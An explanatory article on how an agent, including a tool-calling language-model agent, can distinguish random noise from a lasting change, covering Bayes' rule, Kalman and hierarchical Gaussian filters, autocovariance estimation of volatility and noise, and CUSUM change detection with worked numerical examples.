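# Noise or change? How an agent can tell expected variability from a changed environment or task

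## What is the difference between noise and regime change, and why does it matter to an agent?

In psychology and computer science, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and adjusts to the results, such as a rat in a maze, a commuter, or a program built around a language model. No agent predicts its surroundings perfectly, so surprising results are common, and they have two broad explanations. The process behind the result may be variable but unchanged, as when a fair coin lands tails four times in a row, or the process may have changed, so that what the agent learned about it is no longer true.

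Noise and regime change usually call for different responses. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the example of a slow drive to work. The driver should take the same road tomorrow if a lorry broke down, but should consider another if long roadworks have begun. The delay can look the same to the driver in both cases.

### A tool that fails one time in ten

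Suppose a software agent looks up prices through an online tool, and for months one call in ten has failed at random. Then the company behind the tool moves it to a weaker server without telling anyone, and three calls in ten start to fail. When the agent's next call fails, the failure is consistent with either rate. A language model running the agent has little else to go on because, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes, a failed call reaches the model only as text in its work history.

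The failure is still a small hint. Write *h* for the probability that the change arrived with this very call. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(change | failure) = 0.3*h* / (0.3*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*))

If *h* is 1%, one failure raises the probability of a change to about 3%, which gives the agent little reason to act. If the tool normally failed only once in a thousand calls and everything else were the same, one failure would raise that probability from 1% to about 75%. How strongly a surprise indicates a change depends heavily on how much variability the agent had reason to expect.

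Real tools fail in more varied ways. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied tools that language models reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They separate permanent failures, which recur on every call until someone fixes the cause, from transient ones, which clear by themselves, and intermittent ones, which come and go in bursts. Of the 13,824 failures they sorted from public software repositories, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. These shares of reported incidents are a poor guide to how often tools fail in use, because people seldom report a dropped connection that quickly recovers. The price tool doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Its change is lasting, but it still works seven times out of ten, so the change is much harder to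 spot than an outright breakdown.

### The basic terms

*Noise*, or stochasticity, is variation in outcomes while the process producing them stays the same. The occasional failed call at the 10% rate is noise, and so are the failures at the 30% rate once that rate has become normal. A *regime change* is a lasting change in the process or in the agent's task, and the *change-point* is the moment it happens. The *hazard rate* is the probability that a change-point occurs at any step. A tool whose failure rate shifts on average once in 500 calls has a hazard rate of 0.2% per call. *Volatility* is a broader term for how fast or how often the hidden state of the environment changes. Here, the hidden state is the true failure rate, which the agent never observes directly.

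An *outlier* is an extreme outcome that does not last and does not signal a regime change. Response times can contain outliers, but a record of passes and fails really can't, because no failure is more extreme than another. If a tool that normally answers in two seconds once takes forty, ordinary noise probably doesn't explain the delay, yet later calls may be unaffected. Quality engineers have long distinguished such isolated events from lasting changes. *Intelligent Process Abnormal Patterns Recognition and Diagnosis Based on Fuzzy Logic* sorts the causes of odd factory readings into three kinds: isolated causes, such as a recording mistake; causes that shift the average, such as a broken tool or a new supplier; and causes that move the average gradually.

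Research on learning also distinguishes sudden from gradual change. In their review, *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) use the example of a bakery whose pastries vary a little from day to day and whose average quality jumps when a new pastry chef arrives. Change-point models describe such jumps, while volatility models assume that the hidden state drifts a little at every step. If the price tool's failure rate rose by one percentage point a week, it would go from 10% to 30% in twenty weeks without any one week looking much different from the week before. An agent does best to discard most of its earlier learning after a jump, but under drift it does better to discount old results steadily. Bruckner and colleagues note that many realistic environments contain both kinds of change.

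### Expected and unexpected, aleatoric and epistemic

*Expected uncertainty* is unreliability that the agent knows about and has allowed for. *Unexpected uncertainty* is surprise beyond what known unreliability explains, which suggests that the agent's model of the world is wrong. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) illustrates both with someone who checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The usual rate of wrong forecasts is expected uncertainty. If the forecast becomes much less reliable, perhaps because El Niño has set in, the person faces unexpected uncertainty and may start to rely on other signs.

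Machine learning has a different pair. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could in principle repair. It is tempting to lay one pair over the other, with noise as expected and aleatoric, and change as unexpected and epistemic. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* does treat expected and aleatoric uncertainty as two names for one thing. For the price tool at its old, familiar rate that is fine. Elsewhere the pairs come apart:

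| Situation | Has anything changed? | Expected or unexpected? | Aleatoric or epistemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool, known 10% failure rate, one failed call | No | Expected | Aleatoric |
| Brand-new tool, five calls so far | No | Expected, if the agent allows for its own inexperience | Largely epistemic |
| Familiar tool, now failing 30% of the time, agent still assumes 10% | Yes | Unexpected, once failures pile up | Aleatoric for each call, epistemic for the rate |
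| Tool whose failure rate is known to shift about once in 500 calls | Perhaps | Expected, as far as the frequency of shifts goes | Aleatoric for when the next shift comes, epistemic for whether one has already come |

An agent can lack knowledge without anything having changed, as with the brand-new tool. Bruckner and colleagues call this estimation uncertainty. A customer who has tried a pastry once has a poor idea of its average quality, even if the recipe never varies. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011) therefore uses three levels, separating estimation uncertainty from irreducible risk and from sudden jumps. The tool with the known hazard rate poses a different problem. An agent that has watched it for years knows roughly how often it changes and can plan for that as it plans for failed calls, but it does not know whether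 a change has already happened on a given day.

Specialists do not agree about the machine-learning terms either. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed an unknown probability down to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but almost zero if it depends on how many remain. An agent deciding between "still 10%" and "now 30%" faces a milder version of this problem. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that tools make the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even less clear. A bad reading from an unreliable service counts as aleatoric when it arrives, but the agent can often reduce the uncertainty by querying the service again.

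The terminology is muddled partly for historical reasons. Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control at Bell Labs in the first half of the twentieth century, divided variation into "chance" and "assignable" causes, which W. Edwards Deming later renamed common and special causes. Statisticians then developed sequential procedures that test for a change after every new observation. The expected/unexpected pair came from neuroscience in 2002, when Yu and Dayan's *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* linked the two kinds to the brain chemicals acetylcholine and noradrenaline, respectively. In their earlier model, more uncertainty about the current context slowed learning about it. They had expected the opposite, and concluded that they had "incorrectly fused different sorts of uncertainty". Their expected uncertainty was about estimated parameters, which a machine-learning researcher would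 call epistemic. Dayan's *Acetylcholine, Norepinephrine, and Spatial Attention* (2003) also applied the term to known variability, so it has covered both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty almost from the start.

### When the task changes and the world does not

A regime change can also be a change in the agent's task. Suppose a user who wanted the lowest price now needs the fastest delivery. The price tool still returns correct prices, fails as often as before, and behaves as the agent predicts, but finding the lowest price no longer helps the user. The agent can't detect this change by monitoring the tool. It needs evidence from the user, such as a new instruction, a correction, or an answer the user ignores.

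Psychologists often say that "the task changed" when they mean that the environment did. In an experiment that Yu and Dayan proposed in 2005, people see several coloured arrows and then respond as soon as a light appears on the left or right. One colour imperfectly predicts the side, and the experimenter can switch the predictive colour without warning. The participants' job stays the same, so in the terms used here, only their environment has changed.

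Evidence about the task is noisy, since a user may reject a good answer out of haste. The task can also be unfamiliar at first, like a brand-new tool. Kirchhof and colleagues stress that it may be unclear when a conversation begins, so a message that looks like a new goal may be the original goal, stated fully for the first time. Uncertainty about the task and uncertainty about the environment also call for different remedies. Lin and colleagues recommend asking a clarifying question when the request is ambiguous, and looking something up or handing over when the agent lacks a fact. Asking the user whether the price tool has moved to a weaker server would usually waste time.

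### Two ways to be wrong

An agent that mistakes a regime change for noise commits *over-trust*, which means it keeps relying on a model of the world that the change has made unreliable. Suppose a job needs ten price lookups and the agent retries each failed call once. At the old failure rate, each lookup succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. At the new rate, those figures fall to 91% and about 39%. (Both sets of figures assume independent failures; bursts would change them.) An agent that keeps the same plan now fails most of its jobs, even though no single failure looks unusual.

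Agents make cruder forms of the error when tools break down outright. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists looping on persistent faults among the ways agents go wrong after a failed call. Such looping amounts to applying a remedy for noise to a lasting fault. In an example from *When Tools Fail* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, one tool returns a permanent error and the failing model keeps calling later tools when it should have stopped.

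The opposite error is *needless halting*, which means stopping, deferring or asking for help because ordinary noise looked like a regime change. At the old rate, an agent that stopped at the first failed call would abandon about 65% of ten-call jobs even though nothing had changed.

Mistaking noise for change also does damage when the agent keeps going and adjusts. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018), student volunteers fired a toy catapult. When they left the settings alone, the band of normal variation was 11.1 inches wide. When they could adjust the catapult to hit a target, it grew to 28.1 inches. With a steadier grip, a consistent release and no target, it shrank to 8.9 inches. This was a classroom demonstration with a few dozen launches, so the exact sizes mean little, but the increase is expected in theory because correcting each shot by the full random error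 of the previous one doubles the variance.

Shewhart described both mistakes, treating noise as change and treating change as noise. Shraim repeats his point that, with a given way of judging the evidence, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Shewhart tried to keep both at a tolerable level with his control chart.

### Why one uncertainty number cannot prevent both

An obvious safeguard would be to have the agent track how uncertain it is and become more careful when the number is high. The trouble is that noise and volatility both push the number up. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, works with a model in which a hidden quantity drifts at random, with variance *v* per step (volatility), and each observation adds noise with variance *s*. The best estimate moves toward each new result by a fraction *K* of the prediction error, known as the *learning rate*:

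*K* = (*P* + *v*) / (*P* + *v* + *s*)

Here *P* is the variance of the agent's estimate after the previous observation. *K* increases with volatility, because old results become outdated, and decreases with noise, because each new result is less informative.

For example, an agent tracks the response times of two tools in seconds. Tool A's true speed changes a lot, and its readings have fairly little noise (*v* = 3.2, *s* = 1). Tool B's true speed hardly changes, but its readings are noisy (*v* = 0.2, *s* = 4). After many calls, Piray's equations give the same uncertainty for both tools, with a variance of 0.8 for the current speed and 5 for the next response. If each tool then responds two seconds later than forecast, the agent should raise its estimate by 1.6 seconds for tool A (*K* = 0.8) and by 0.4 seconds for tool B (*K* = 0.2).

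A rule that stops the agent whenever uncertainty passes a threshold would treat A and B alike. With a low threshold, the agent stops for B's harmless noise, and with a high one, it carries on with A when its knowledge of A may be out of date. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for language-model agents, which cannot tell from a single score whether to ask the user or look something up. Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that even separate aleatoric and epistemic scores are enough.

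The same distinction matters for exploration, or trying an option partly to learn about it. Piray proves that the value of the information from trying an option never decreases as its volatility increases, and never increases as its noise increases. Several standard methods explore an option more when either increases, so they spend effort on the options they can learn least from. However, the proof assumes *v* and *s* are known, whereas in practice an agent usually has to estimate them from the same results it is trying to interpret.

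## Can noise and change be told apart from observations alone?

An agent can often work out from a long run of outcomes how much of the variability comes from volatility *v* and how much from noise *s*, provided it assumes something about how noise behaves. A single outcome isn't enough, because noise and change differ in the patterns they produce over time.

### The Kalman filter

The simplest model is the one behind Piray's learning-rate formula. Written out, with *x* for the hidden value, such as the true speed of an online tool, and *o* for the outcome, it is:

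*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

*o*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *n*ₜ

The movement *e* has variance *v*, the noise *n* has variance *s*, and both follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the agent knows *v* and *s*, the best way to track *x* is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter keeps an estimate *m* of the hidden value and that estimate's variance *P*. Each new outcome triggers four calculations:

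1. The prediction error is *δ* = *o* − *m*.
2. The learning rate is *K* = (*P* + *v*) / (*P* + *v* + *s*).
3. The new estimate is *m* + *Kδ*.
4. The new variance is (1 − *K*)(*P* + *v*).

*P* + *v* is the agent's uncertainty about the hidden value just before the outcome arrives. It combines the uncertainty left from the previous step with the uncertainty added by any movement since then. Adding *s* gives the variance of the outcome. *K* is the share of that variance that comes from not knowing the hidden value, so it rises with *v* and falls with *s*. The fourth calculation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the hidden value, because the agent has learned from the outcome.

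An agent may start out knowing almost nothing (*P* = 100) about a new tool with *v* = 1 and *s* = 4. Its learning rate is then 0.96 for the first response, followed by 0.55, 0.44 and 0.41, and it settles at 0.39. The early values are high only because the agent is inexperienced with the tool.

The filter splits every surprise between noise and change in a fixed proportion, rather than attributing it to one or the other. At a learning rate of 0.39, a response five seconds later than forecast moves the estimate by about two seconds, and the other three are treated as noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation*, point out that the learning rate depends on how many outcomes the filter has seen and not on their pattern, so a run of surprising results does not raise it. Any judgement about noise and change has to be made beforehand, in choosing *v* and *s*.

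Only their ratio matters in the long run. With *q* = *v*/*s*, the steady-state equations in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) give

*K* = (√(*q*² + 4*q*) − *q*) / 2

*Hierarchical Variational Kalman Filtering* (2026) proves more generally that multiplying every variance by the same number leaves the learning rate unchanged. If a tool's true speed and its random delays both become ten times as variable, the agent should keep learning at the same rate.

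### What noise and drift leave behind

Suppose a tool that has been answering in two seconds takes seven. The filter's prediction had variance *P* + *v* + *s*, and these three terms affect the probability of a seven-second answer only through their sum. An agent that swapped its values for *v* and *s* would therefore find the outcome exactly as surprising.

The next response is more informative, because noise tends to reverse at the next step while a change in the hidden value persists. If the delay was noise, the next response will probably take about two seconds, and the step-to-step differences will be about +5 and then −5. If the tool's true speed changed, the next response will probably take about seven seconds, and the differences will be about +5 and then roughly 0.

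The algebra is short. The difference between two neighbouring outcomes is

*d*ₜ = *o*ₜ − *o*ₜ₋₁ = *e*ₜ + *n*ₜ − *n*ₜ₋₁

These three terms are independent, so their variances add up to *v* + 2*s*. The difference before it is *e*ₜ₋₁ + *n*ₜ₋₁ − *n*ₜ₋₂. The two differences share only *n*ₜ₋₁, which enters them with opposite signs, so the average product of neighbouring differences (the lag-one autocovariance) is −*s*. Differences further apart share no terms, so their autocovariance is zero. An agent can therefore calculate both *s* and *v* from the variance and autocovariance of the differences. The noise *s* is the lag-one autocovariance with its sign reversed, and the volatility *v* is the variance of the differences plus twice the lag-one autocovariance.

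Biophysicists use the same result to follow molecules under a microscope. In *Maximum likelihood estimates of diffusion coefficients from single-particle tracking experiments* (Bullerjahn and Hummer, 2020), *v* corresponds to the molecule's random motion and *s* to the error in locating it. *Riemannian Trust-Region based Adaptive Kalman filter with unknown noise Covariance matrices* (2021) applies a similar method to engineering systems with many hidden quantities, where the autocovariance is again zero beyond a fixed lag.

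Here are two tools, one with jittery response times and one whose true speed drifts quickly:

| | Jittery tool | Drifting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility *v* | 1 | 7 |
| Noise *s* | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of step-to-step differences | 9 | 9 |
| Lag-one autocovariance | −4 | −1 |
| Best steady learning rate | 0.39 | 0.89 |

An agent that measured only how much the response times vary could not tell the tools apart, yet it should learn more than twice as fast about the drifting one. If the agent uses the drifting tool's learning rate on the jittery tool, the average squared error of its estimate doubles, from about 1.6 to 3.2. Using the jittery tool's rate on the drifting tool raises the error almost fivefold, from about 0.9 to 4.4. With these numbers, mistaking change for noise is much worse than mistaking noise for change, though other values of *v* and *s* would give a different balance.

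The same arithmetic separates an outlier from a lasting jump. Suppose that, in a record of 100 differences, a tool that usually takes two seconds takes forty once and then recovers. This adds about 14 to the estimate of *s* and nothing to the estimate of *v*. If the tool stays at forty seconds, the estimate of *v* rises by about 14 instead, and the estimate of *s* does not change. The outlier still does harm, because it makes the agent overestimate the tool's noise and respond too slowly to a real change. Outliers also distort a related engineering method, which estimates both variances from the autocovariances of the filter's prediction errors. *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square* (2026) develops a version that is less sensitive to extreme readings.

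### Estimating both while learning

Those formulas need a stored record and assume that *v* and *s* stay constant. Piray and Daw wanted a model of an animal or person who learns from each outcome as it comes, while both quantities may be changing. An exact calculation isn't feasible, so they used a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of weighted guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a pair of values for *v* and *s* with its own Kalman filter, and 100 particles were enough. On each trial, the model

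1. shifts every particle's *v* and *s* slightly at random;
2. gives more weight to particles that made the new outcome more probable, and replaces poor guesses with copies of good ones when too few particles hold most of the weight;
3. updates each particle's Kalman filter.

The model's overall learning rate is the weighted average across particles.

A particle's weight depends on *P* + *v* + *s*, so a single outcome still can't separate *v* from *s*. Later outcomes can help, because particles with different values go on to make different predictions. Suppose one particle has the jittery tool's values, another has the drifting tool's, and both predict a two-second response. After a seven-second response, the jittery particle predicts about 4.0 seconds for the next one and the drifting particle about 6.4. If the next response also takes seven seconds, it is 1.7 times as probable under the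 drifting particle. If it takes two seconds, it is 2.6 times as probable under the jittery one. Neither ratio is conclusive, but evidence can accumulate because such ratios multiply over many trials.

In simulations with two levels of volatility and two of noise, the model's estimates followed the true values. Its learning rate correctly rose with volatility and fell with noise.

The estimates of *v* and *s* depend on each other because of *explaining away*: when two causes could have produced the same effect, evidence for one makes the other less probable. A commuter stuck in traffic who hears about a broken-down lorry has less reason to suspect roadworks. Similarly, the more of the surprise in a record the model attributes to noise, the less it attributes to volatility.

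The timing of surprises determines whether they are attributed to noise or to change, and Piray and Daw used this to reconcile two sets of animal experiments that seemed to conflict. Geoffrey Hall and John Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone and then made the shock stronger. Rats that had heard a few tones without any shock just before the switch learned about the stronger shock faster. In the other experiments, animals that had been rewarded after only some of the cues from the beginning took longer to adjust when the rewards stopped than animals that had been rewarded every time. Surprises sped up learning in the first case and slowed it in the second. Piray and Daw's model, which estimates both volatility and noise, reproduces both results. A cluster of omissions after steady training raises its estimate of volatility, while omissions scattered evenly through training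 mainly raise its estimate of noise. A model that estimates only volatility gets the second result wrong. Piray and Daw accept that many of the individual findings they simulate could have other explanations.

### Learners that lack one explanation

To mimic the effect of a brain injury, Piray and Daw also held either *s* or *v* at its starting value, so that their model had only one way to account for extra surprise. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) call the altered models *stochasticity-blind* and *volatility-blind* learners, and also found volunteers whose behaviour fitted each pattern.

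A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Suppose that *v* and *s* both start at 1, which makes the best learning rate 0.62. Each blind learner assumes that one of them is still 1 and works out the other from the variance of the differences, *v* + 2*s*. If noise rises to 4, that variance rises from 3 to 9. The stochasticity-blind learner still assumes *s* = 1, so it concludes that *v* must be 7. If volatility rises to 7 instead, the variance is again 9, and the volatility-blind learner, still assuming *v* = 1, concludes that *s* must be 4. Their long-run learning rates are:

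| Learner | At the start | After noise rises to 4 | After volatility rises to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Stochasticity-blind | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Volatility-blind | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The stochasticity-blind learner raises its learning rate when it should lower it, and the volatility-blind learner lowers its learning rate when it should raise it. Piray and Daw's full model, which uses the whole sequence of outcomes, shows the same reversals. A learner that can't represent noise mistakes it for volatility rather than ignoring it, so its learning rate moves in the wrong direction.

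Fang and Piray argue that this reversal distinguishes the two kinds of blindness from a general tendency to learn too fast or too slowly. An agent that overreacts to everything has a high learning rate throughout but should still lower it somewhat when noise increases.

A model can confuse noise with volatility without being completely blind to either. In a less extreme version of Piray and Daw's model, the estimates of both can change but one adapts more slowly, so the model attributes more of the surprise to the other. Pulcu and Browning found that a merely coarse estimate of noise was enough for a model to mistake noise for volatility.

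### The hierarchical Gaussian filter

The hierarchical Gaussian filter (HGF), which Christoph Mathys and colleagues introduced in 2011, is a widely used model in this field. It puts a second hidden quantity above the first. The lower one is the value the agent wants to know, and the upper one, *z*, controls how far the lower one moves at each step:

*v* = exp(*κz* + *ω*)

Here *ω* sets a baseline, *κ* sets how strongly *z* matters, and *z* itself drifts. The exponential keeps the variance positive.

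After each outcome, the filter updates its estimate of the value much as a Kalman filter does, then updates *z* using a *volatility prediction error*. This error is positive when the squared surprise is larger than the filter predicted, which raises estimated volatility and speeds up learning. It is negative when outcomes are more predictable than the filter predicted, which slows learning. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) identifies this link between levels as the HGF's signature contribution. The updates are simple formulas, so the HGF doesn't need a collection of particles, and researchers can fit it to one person's choices.

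The original HGF treats *s* as fixed. If the noise increases, the squared surprises grow, and the filter can account for them only by raising its estimate of volatility. Piray and Daw therefore group earlier models that estimate only volatility with their stochasticity-blind learner. A psychologist who fits such a model to a patient's choices may report that the patient is unusually sensitive to volatility when the patient actually has trouble recognising noise.

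Weber, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, added another hidden quantity that controls the noise in the observations. In one of their simulations, an agent tracks a hidden location through two cues, such as a sight and a sound, that become unreliable at different times. The filter detects the jumps in noise and relies more on whichever cue is currently precise. This is easier than the problem Piray and Daw set, because a real movement shifts both cues while noise usually shifts only one.

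Simple formulas may not be enough to tell noise from change in a single stream of outcomes. Piray and Daw tried to build a filter similar to the HGF for unknown noise and found it difficult. Such filters simplify computation by treating their estimates of the hidden quantities as independent, which removes much of the dependence that explaining away needs.

Mathys, Legrand and colleagues (2026), in *Robust volatility updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering*, explain a separate problem: after very large surprises, the original formulas could produce a negative variance, which is impossible and stops the program with an error. After a large enough surprise, there may be two plausible values for volatility, one close to the old estimate and one far higher. The original method approximated this belief with a single bell curve, using the belief's curvature at the old estimate. That curvature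 could have the wrong sign, which made the variance negative. The new version makes one approximation near each value and combines them according to how well each fits. This prevents the error, but still summarises two competing explanations as one average and one spread.

### Where the record runs out

Even when the model is right, a short record gives poor estimates. For the jittery tool, the autocovariance formula applied to 100 differences estimates *v* with a standard error of about 1.3. The true value is 1, so the formula could easily return a negative volatility. Methods that use the full probability of the record can reduce the standard error to about 0.4. *Optimizing experimental parameters for tracking of diffusing particles* (2015) reports that the simple formula is practically optimal once the hidden motion is strong enough relative to the noise. For records shorter than about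 20 steps, even a full-probability method is biased. Bullerjahn and Hummer found that it overestimated the hidden motion when *v* equalled *s* and underestimated it when *v* was four times *s*. Pooling many short records removed nearly all of the bias.

The estimates become much worse if the agent must also learn how strongly the hidden value is pulled back towards an average at each step. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, simulated records of 100 observations of such a value and estimated everything from the data. In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in tracking the hidden value was more than 50% larger than it would have been with the true settings. Records of 500 observations reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. It was worst when noise exceeded the real movement, which is when an agent most needs to separate them. The problem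 was milder for the pure random walk used here.

The estimated noise was often near zero, so the model treated almost every fluctuation as real movement. Auger-Méthé and colleagues first noticed this while estimating how far polar bears had walked on drifting sea ice, as opposed to how far the ice had carried them. For three of fifteen bears, the model estimated almost no error in the ice data, although those bears had been on much the same ice as the others. It also estimated some of the longest walking distances for these three, so it probably overstated the energy they had used.

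More data will not help if the agent is wrong about what noise looks like. The Kalman filter assumes that the noise in one outcome is unrelated to the noise in the next, but real noise often comes in bursts. For example, a tool's true speed might never change, while its random delays have a variance of 4 and carry over 80% from one call to the next, as they might on a congested network. The autocovariance formula would then give *v* = 1.28 and *s* = 0.16, which imply a learning rate of 0.90. An agent using that rate would respond to every period of congestion as if the tool had changed.

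*Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012) notes that, in the random-walk-plus-noise model, the correlation between neighbouring differences must lie between −0.5 and 0. A value outside that range suggests that the model is wrong. The congested tool's correlation is −0.1, which is within the range. However, the model also requires differences two steps apart to be uncorrelated, and the tool's have a correlation of −0.08. Chance alone produces correlations of about 0.1 in a record of 100 differences, so the agent would need a far longer record to detect this mismatch.

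Pass-or-fail results need a different calculation, since their variance depends only on the average success rate. Fang and Piray use a model in which a hidden state has two possible values and flips with probability *v* at each step. Each outcome shows the wrong value with probability *s*. The correlation between outcomes *k* steps apart is then (1 − 2*s*)²(1 − 2*v*)ᵏ. Noise lowers this correlation by the same factor at every distance, but change lowers it more as the distance grows. With *v* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.05, the correlations at one, two and three steps are 0.49, 0.29 and 0.17. With *v* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.13, they are 0.49, 0.44 and 0.40, so an agent that compared only neighbouring outcomes would see no difference between the two cases.

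Random variation in binary outcomes is also easy to mistake for change. In another simulation by Weber and colleagues, the probability of success stayed at 50%, but the HGF's estimate of it kept drifting. The estimate improved when the HGF also received noisy readings of the probability itself.

*The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022) finds that the autocovariance method no longer gives a unique answer when unmeasured inputs also act on a system. Different combinations of noise and volatility then fit the same autocovariances, so the agent has to choose between them on other grounds.

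The most useful extra information is often a separate measurement of the noise. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues gave their model the true noise level, the share of badly tracked simulations fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. They also recommend taking several measurements at the same time where possible, which can help more than extending the record. For an agent, that might mean making two calls to a tool at the same time. The hidden speed is the same for both calls, so the difference between the two response times comes only from noise and has variance 2*s*. This works only if the two delays are independent, which they wouldn't be if a congested network slowed both calls.

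## How much evidence does it take to recognise a change?

Return to the price tool, which fails on 10% of calls until the rate rises to 30%. A cautious agent might raise an alarm at the second failure in a row, and a patient one might wait for the fourth. Here is how long each rule takes, on average, to raise an alarm before and after the change:

| Alarm after | Calls until a false alarm, at 10% | Calls until a true alarm, at 30% |
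|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in a row | 110 | 14 |
| 3 failures in a row | 1,110 | 51 |
| 4 failures in a row | 11,110 | 175 |

Each extra failure in a row that the agent requires before concluding that something has changed makes false alarms about ten times rarer and detection more than three times slower. Every detector faces some version of this trade-off, but some detect changes much faster than others at the same false-alarm rate. Counting failures in a row is inefficient because a single success resets the count and discards all the earlier evidence.

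### Measuring the trade-off

Let *T* be the call on which the detector raises its alarm. The *average run length* is the expected value of *T* when nothing ever changes:

ARL = E[*T* | no change]

An ARL of 1,000 means one false alarm per 1,000 calls on average. The *detection delay*, *T* − *c* + 1, is the number of calls from the change-point *c* to the alarm, including the first call at the new rate. Its expected value depends on when the change comes and on the results of the calls before it. The detector is closer to an alarm when the change follows a run of bad luck than when it follows a run of good luck.

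No detector that keeps its ARL above a chosen level has the shortest expected delay for every possible change-point, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain. Statisticians therefore usually compare worst cases. The mathematician Gary Lorden proposed the strictest version in 1971:

Delay = the maximum, over every change-point *c* and every possible earlier record, of E[(*T* − *c* + 1)⁺ | that record]

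The ⁺ means an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. Moshe Pollak's later version averages over the earlier records instead of taking the worst one, but still takes the maximum over change-points.

### The CUSUM rule

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps one number, a running score *W* that starts at zero. After each outcome *x*, the agent

1. calculates the log-likelihood ratio, ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probabilities of that outcome before and after the change;
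2. adds it to the score;
3. resets the score to zero if it has become negative;
4. raises an alarm if the score has reached a threshold *b*.

For the price tool, a failure is three times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the running total. A success is slightly less likely at the new rate (70% against 90%), so it subtracts about 0.25. With a threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, seven failures in a row from zero trigger an alarm. Usually the alarm takes longer and follows a mix of failures and successes. Twelve failures in 36 calls are enough in any order, since the failures add 13.2 and the 24 successes subtract only 6.0.

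The reset is needed because the agent doesn't know when the change will come. Without it, a year of successes would push the score far below zero, and the tool would have to fail for months to bring it back. The reset keeps the score equal to the total counted from whichever starting point gives the strongest evidence of a change. An isolated failure disappears from the score after five successes.

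CUSUM stores only the current score, which helps explain its popularity. Hospitals can use the same pass-or-fail version to check whether a surgical failure rate has risen. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a refinement that gives each patient their own baseline risk, so that a run of very sick patients doesn't look like a decline in care. An agent could similarly assign a higher baseline risk of failure to calls it knows are difficult.

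### Lorden's bound

How fast could any detector be? In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Lorden set out the problem and proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible answer. For a detector whose ARL is at least *γ*, the worst-case delay is at least about

ln *γ* / *D*

*D* is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old:

*D* = Σ *f*₁(*x*) ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), summed over the possible outcomes *x*

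It is the average amount that one outcome adds to the CUSUM score after the change, before any reset. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. For a rise from 10% to 30%, *D* = 0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 = 0.154 nats per call. At one false alarm per 1,000 calls, the formula gives 6.9/0.154, or about 45 calls. Other changes to a tool's failure rate give very different answers:

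| Change in failure rate | Nats per call | ln(1,000)/*D*, in calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 2.303 | 3 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.154 | 45 |
| 30% to 10% | 0.116 | 59 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.087 | 79 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 156 |

A rise in the failure rate from 30% to 50% takes much longer to detect than one from 10% to 30%, even though both are 20 points, because failures were already common. Halving the first rise to 10 points more than triples the delay. An outright breakdown takes only three calls to detect, and for that change CUSUM is equivalent to waiting for three failures in a row. The divergence also depends on direction, so a recovery from 30% to 10% takes longer to confirm than the original rise.

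### Why no detector can do much better

The proof in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) divides a detector's sequence of calls into blocks. If the detector has an ARL of at least 1,000 and each block has ten calls, then in at least one block the chance of a false alarm, given no earlier false alarm, is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. If the chance were higher in every block, the ARL would be below 1,000.

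If the change happens at the start of that block, it affects the detector only by changing how probable each outcome is. It multiplies the probability of any particular record of outcomes by *e* raised to that record's total log-likelihood ratio. After ten calls at the new rate, that total averages 1.54, which makes the factor about 4.7. An alarm that had a 1% chance therefore has very roughly a 5% chance. The alarm becomes likely only when the factor approaches *γ*, which takes about ln *γ*/*D* calls.

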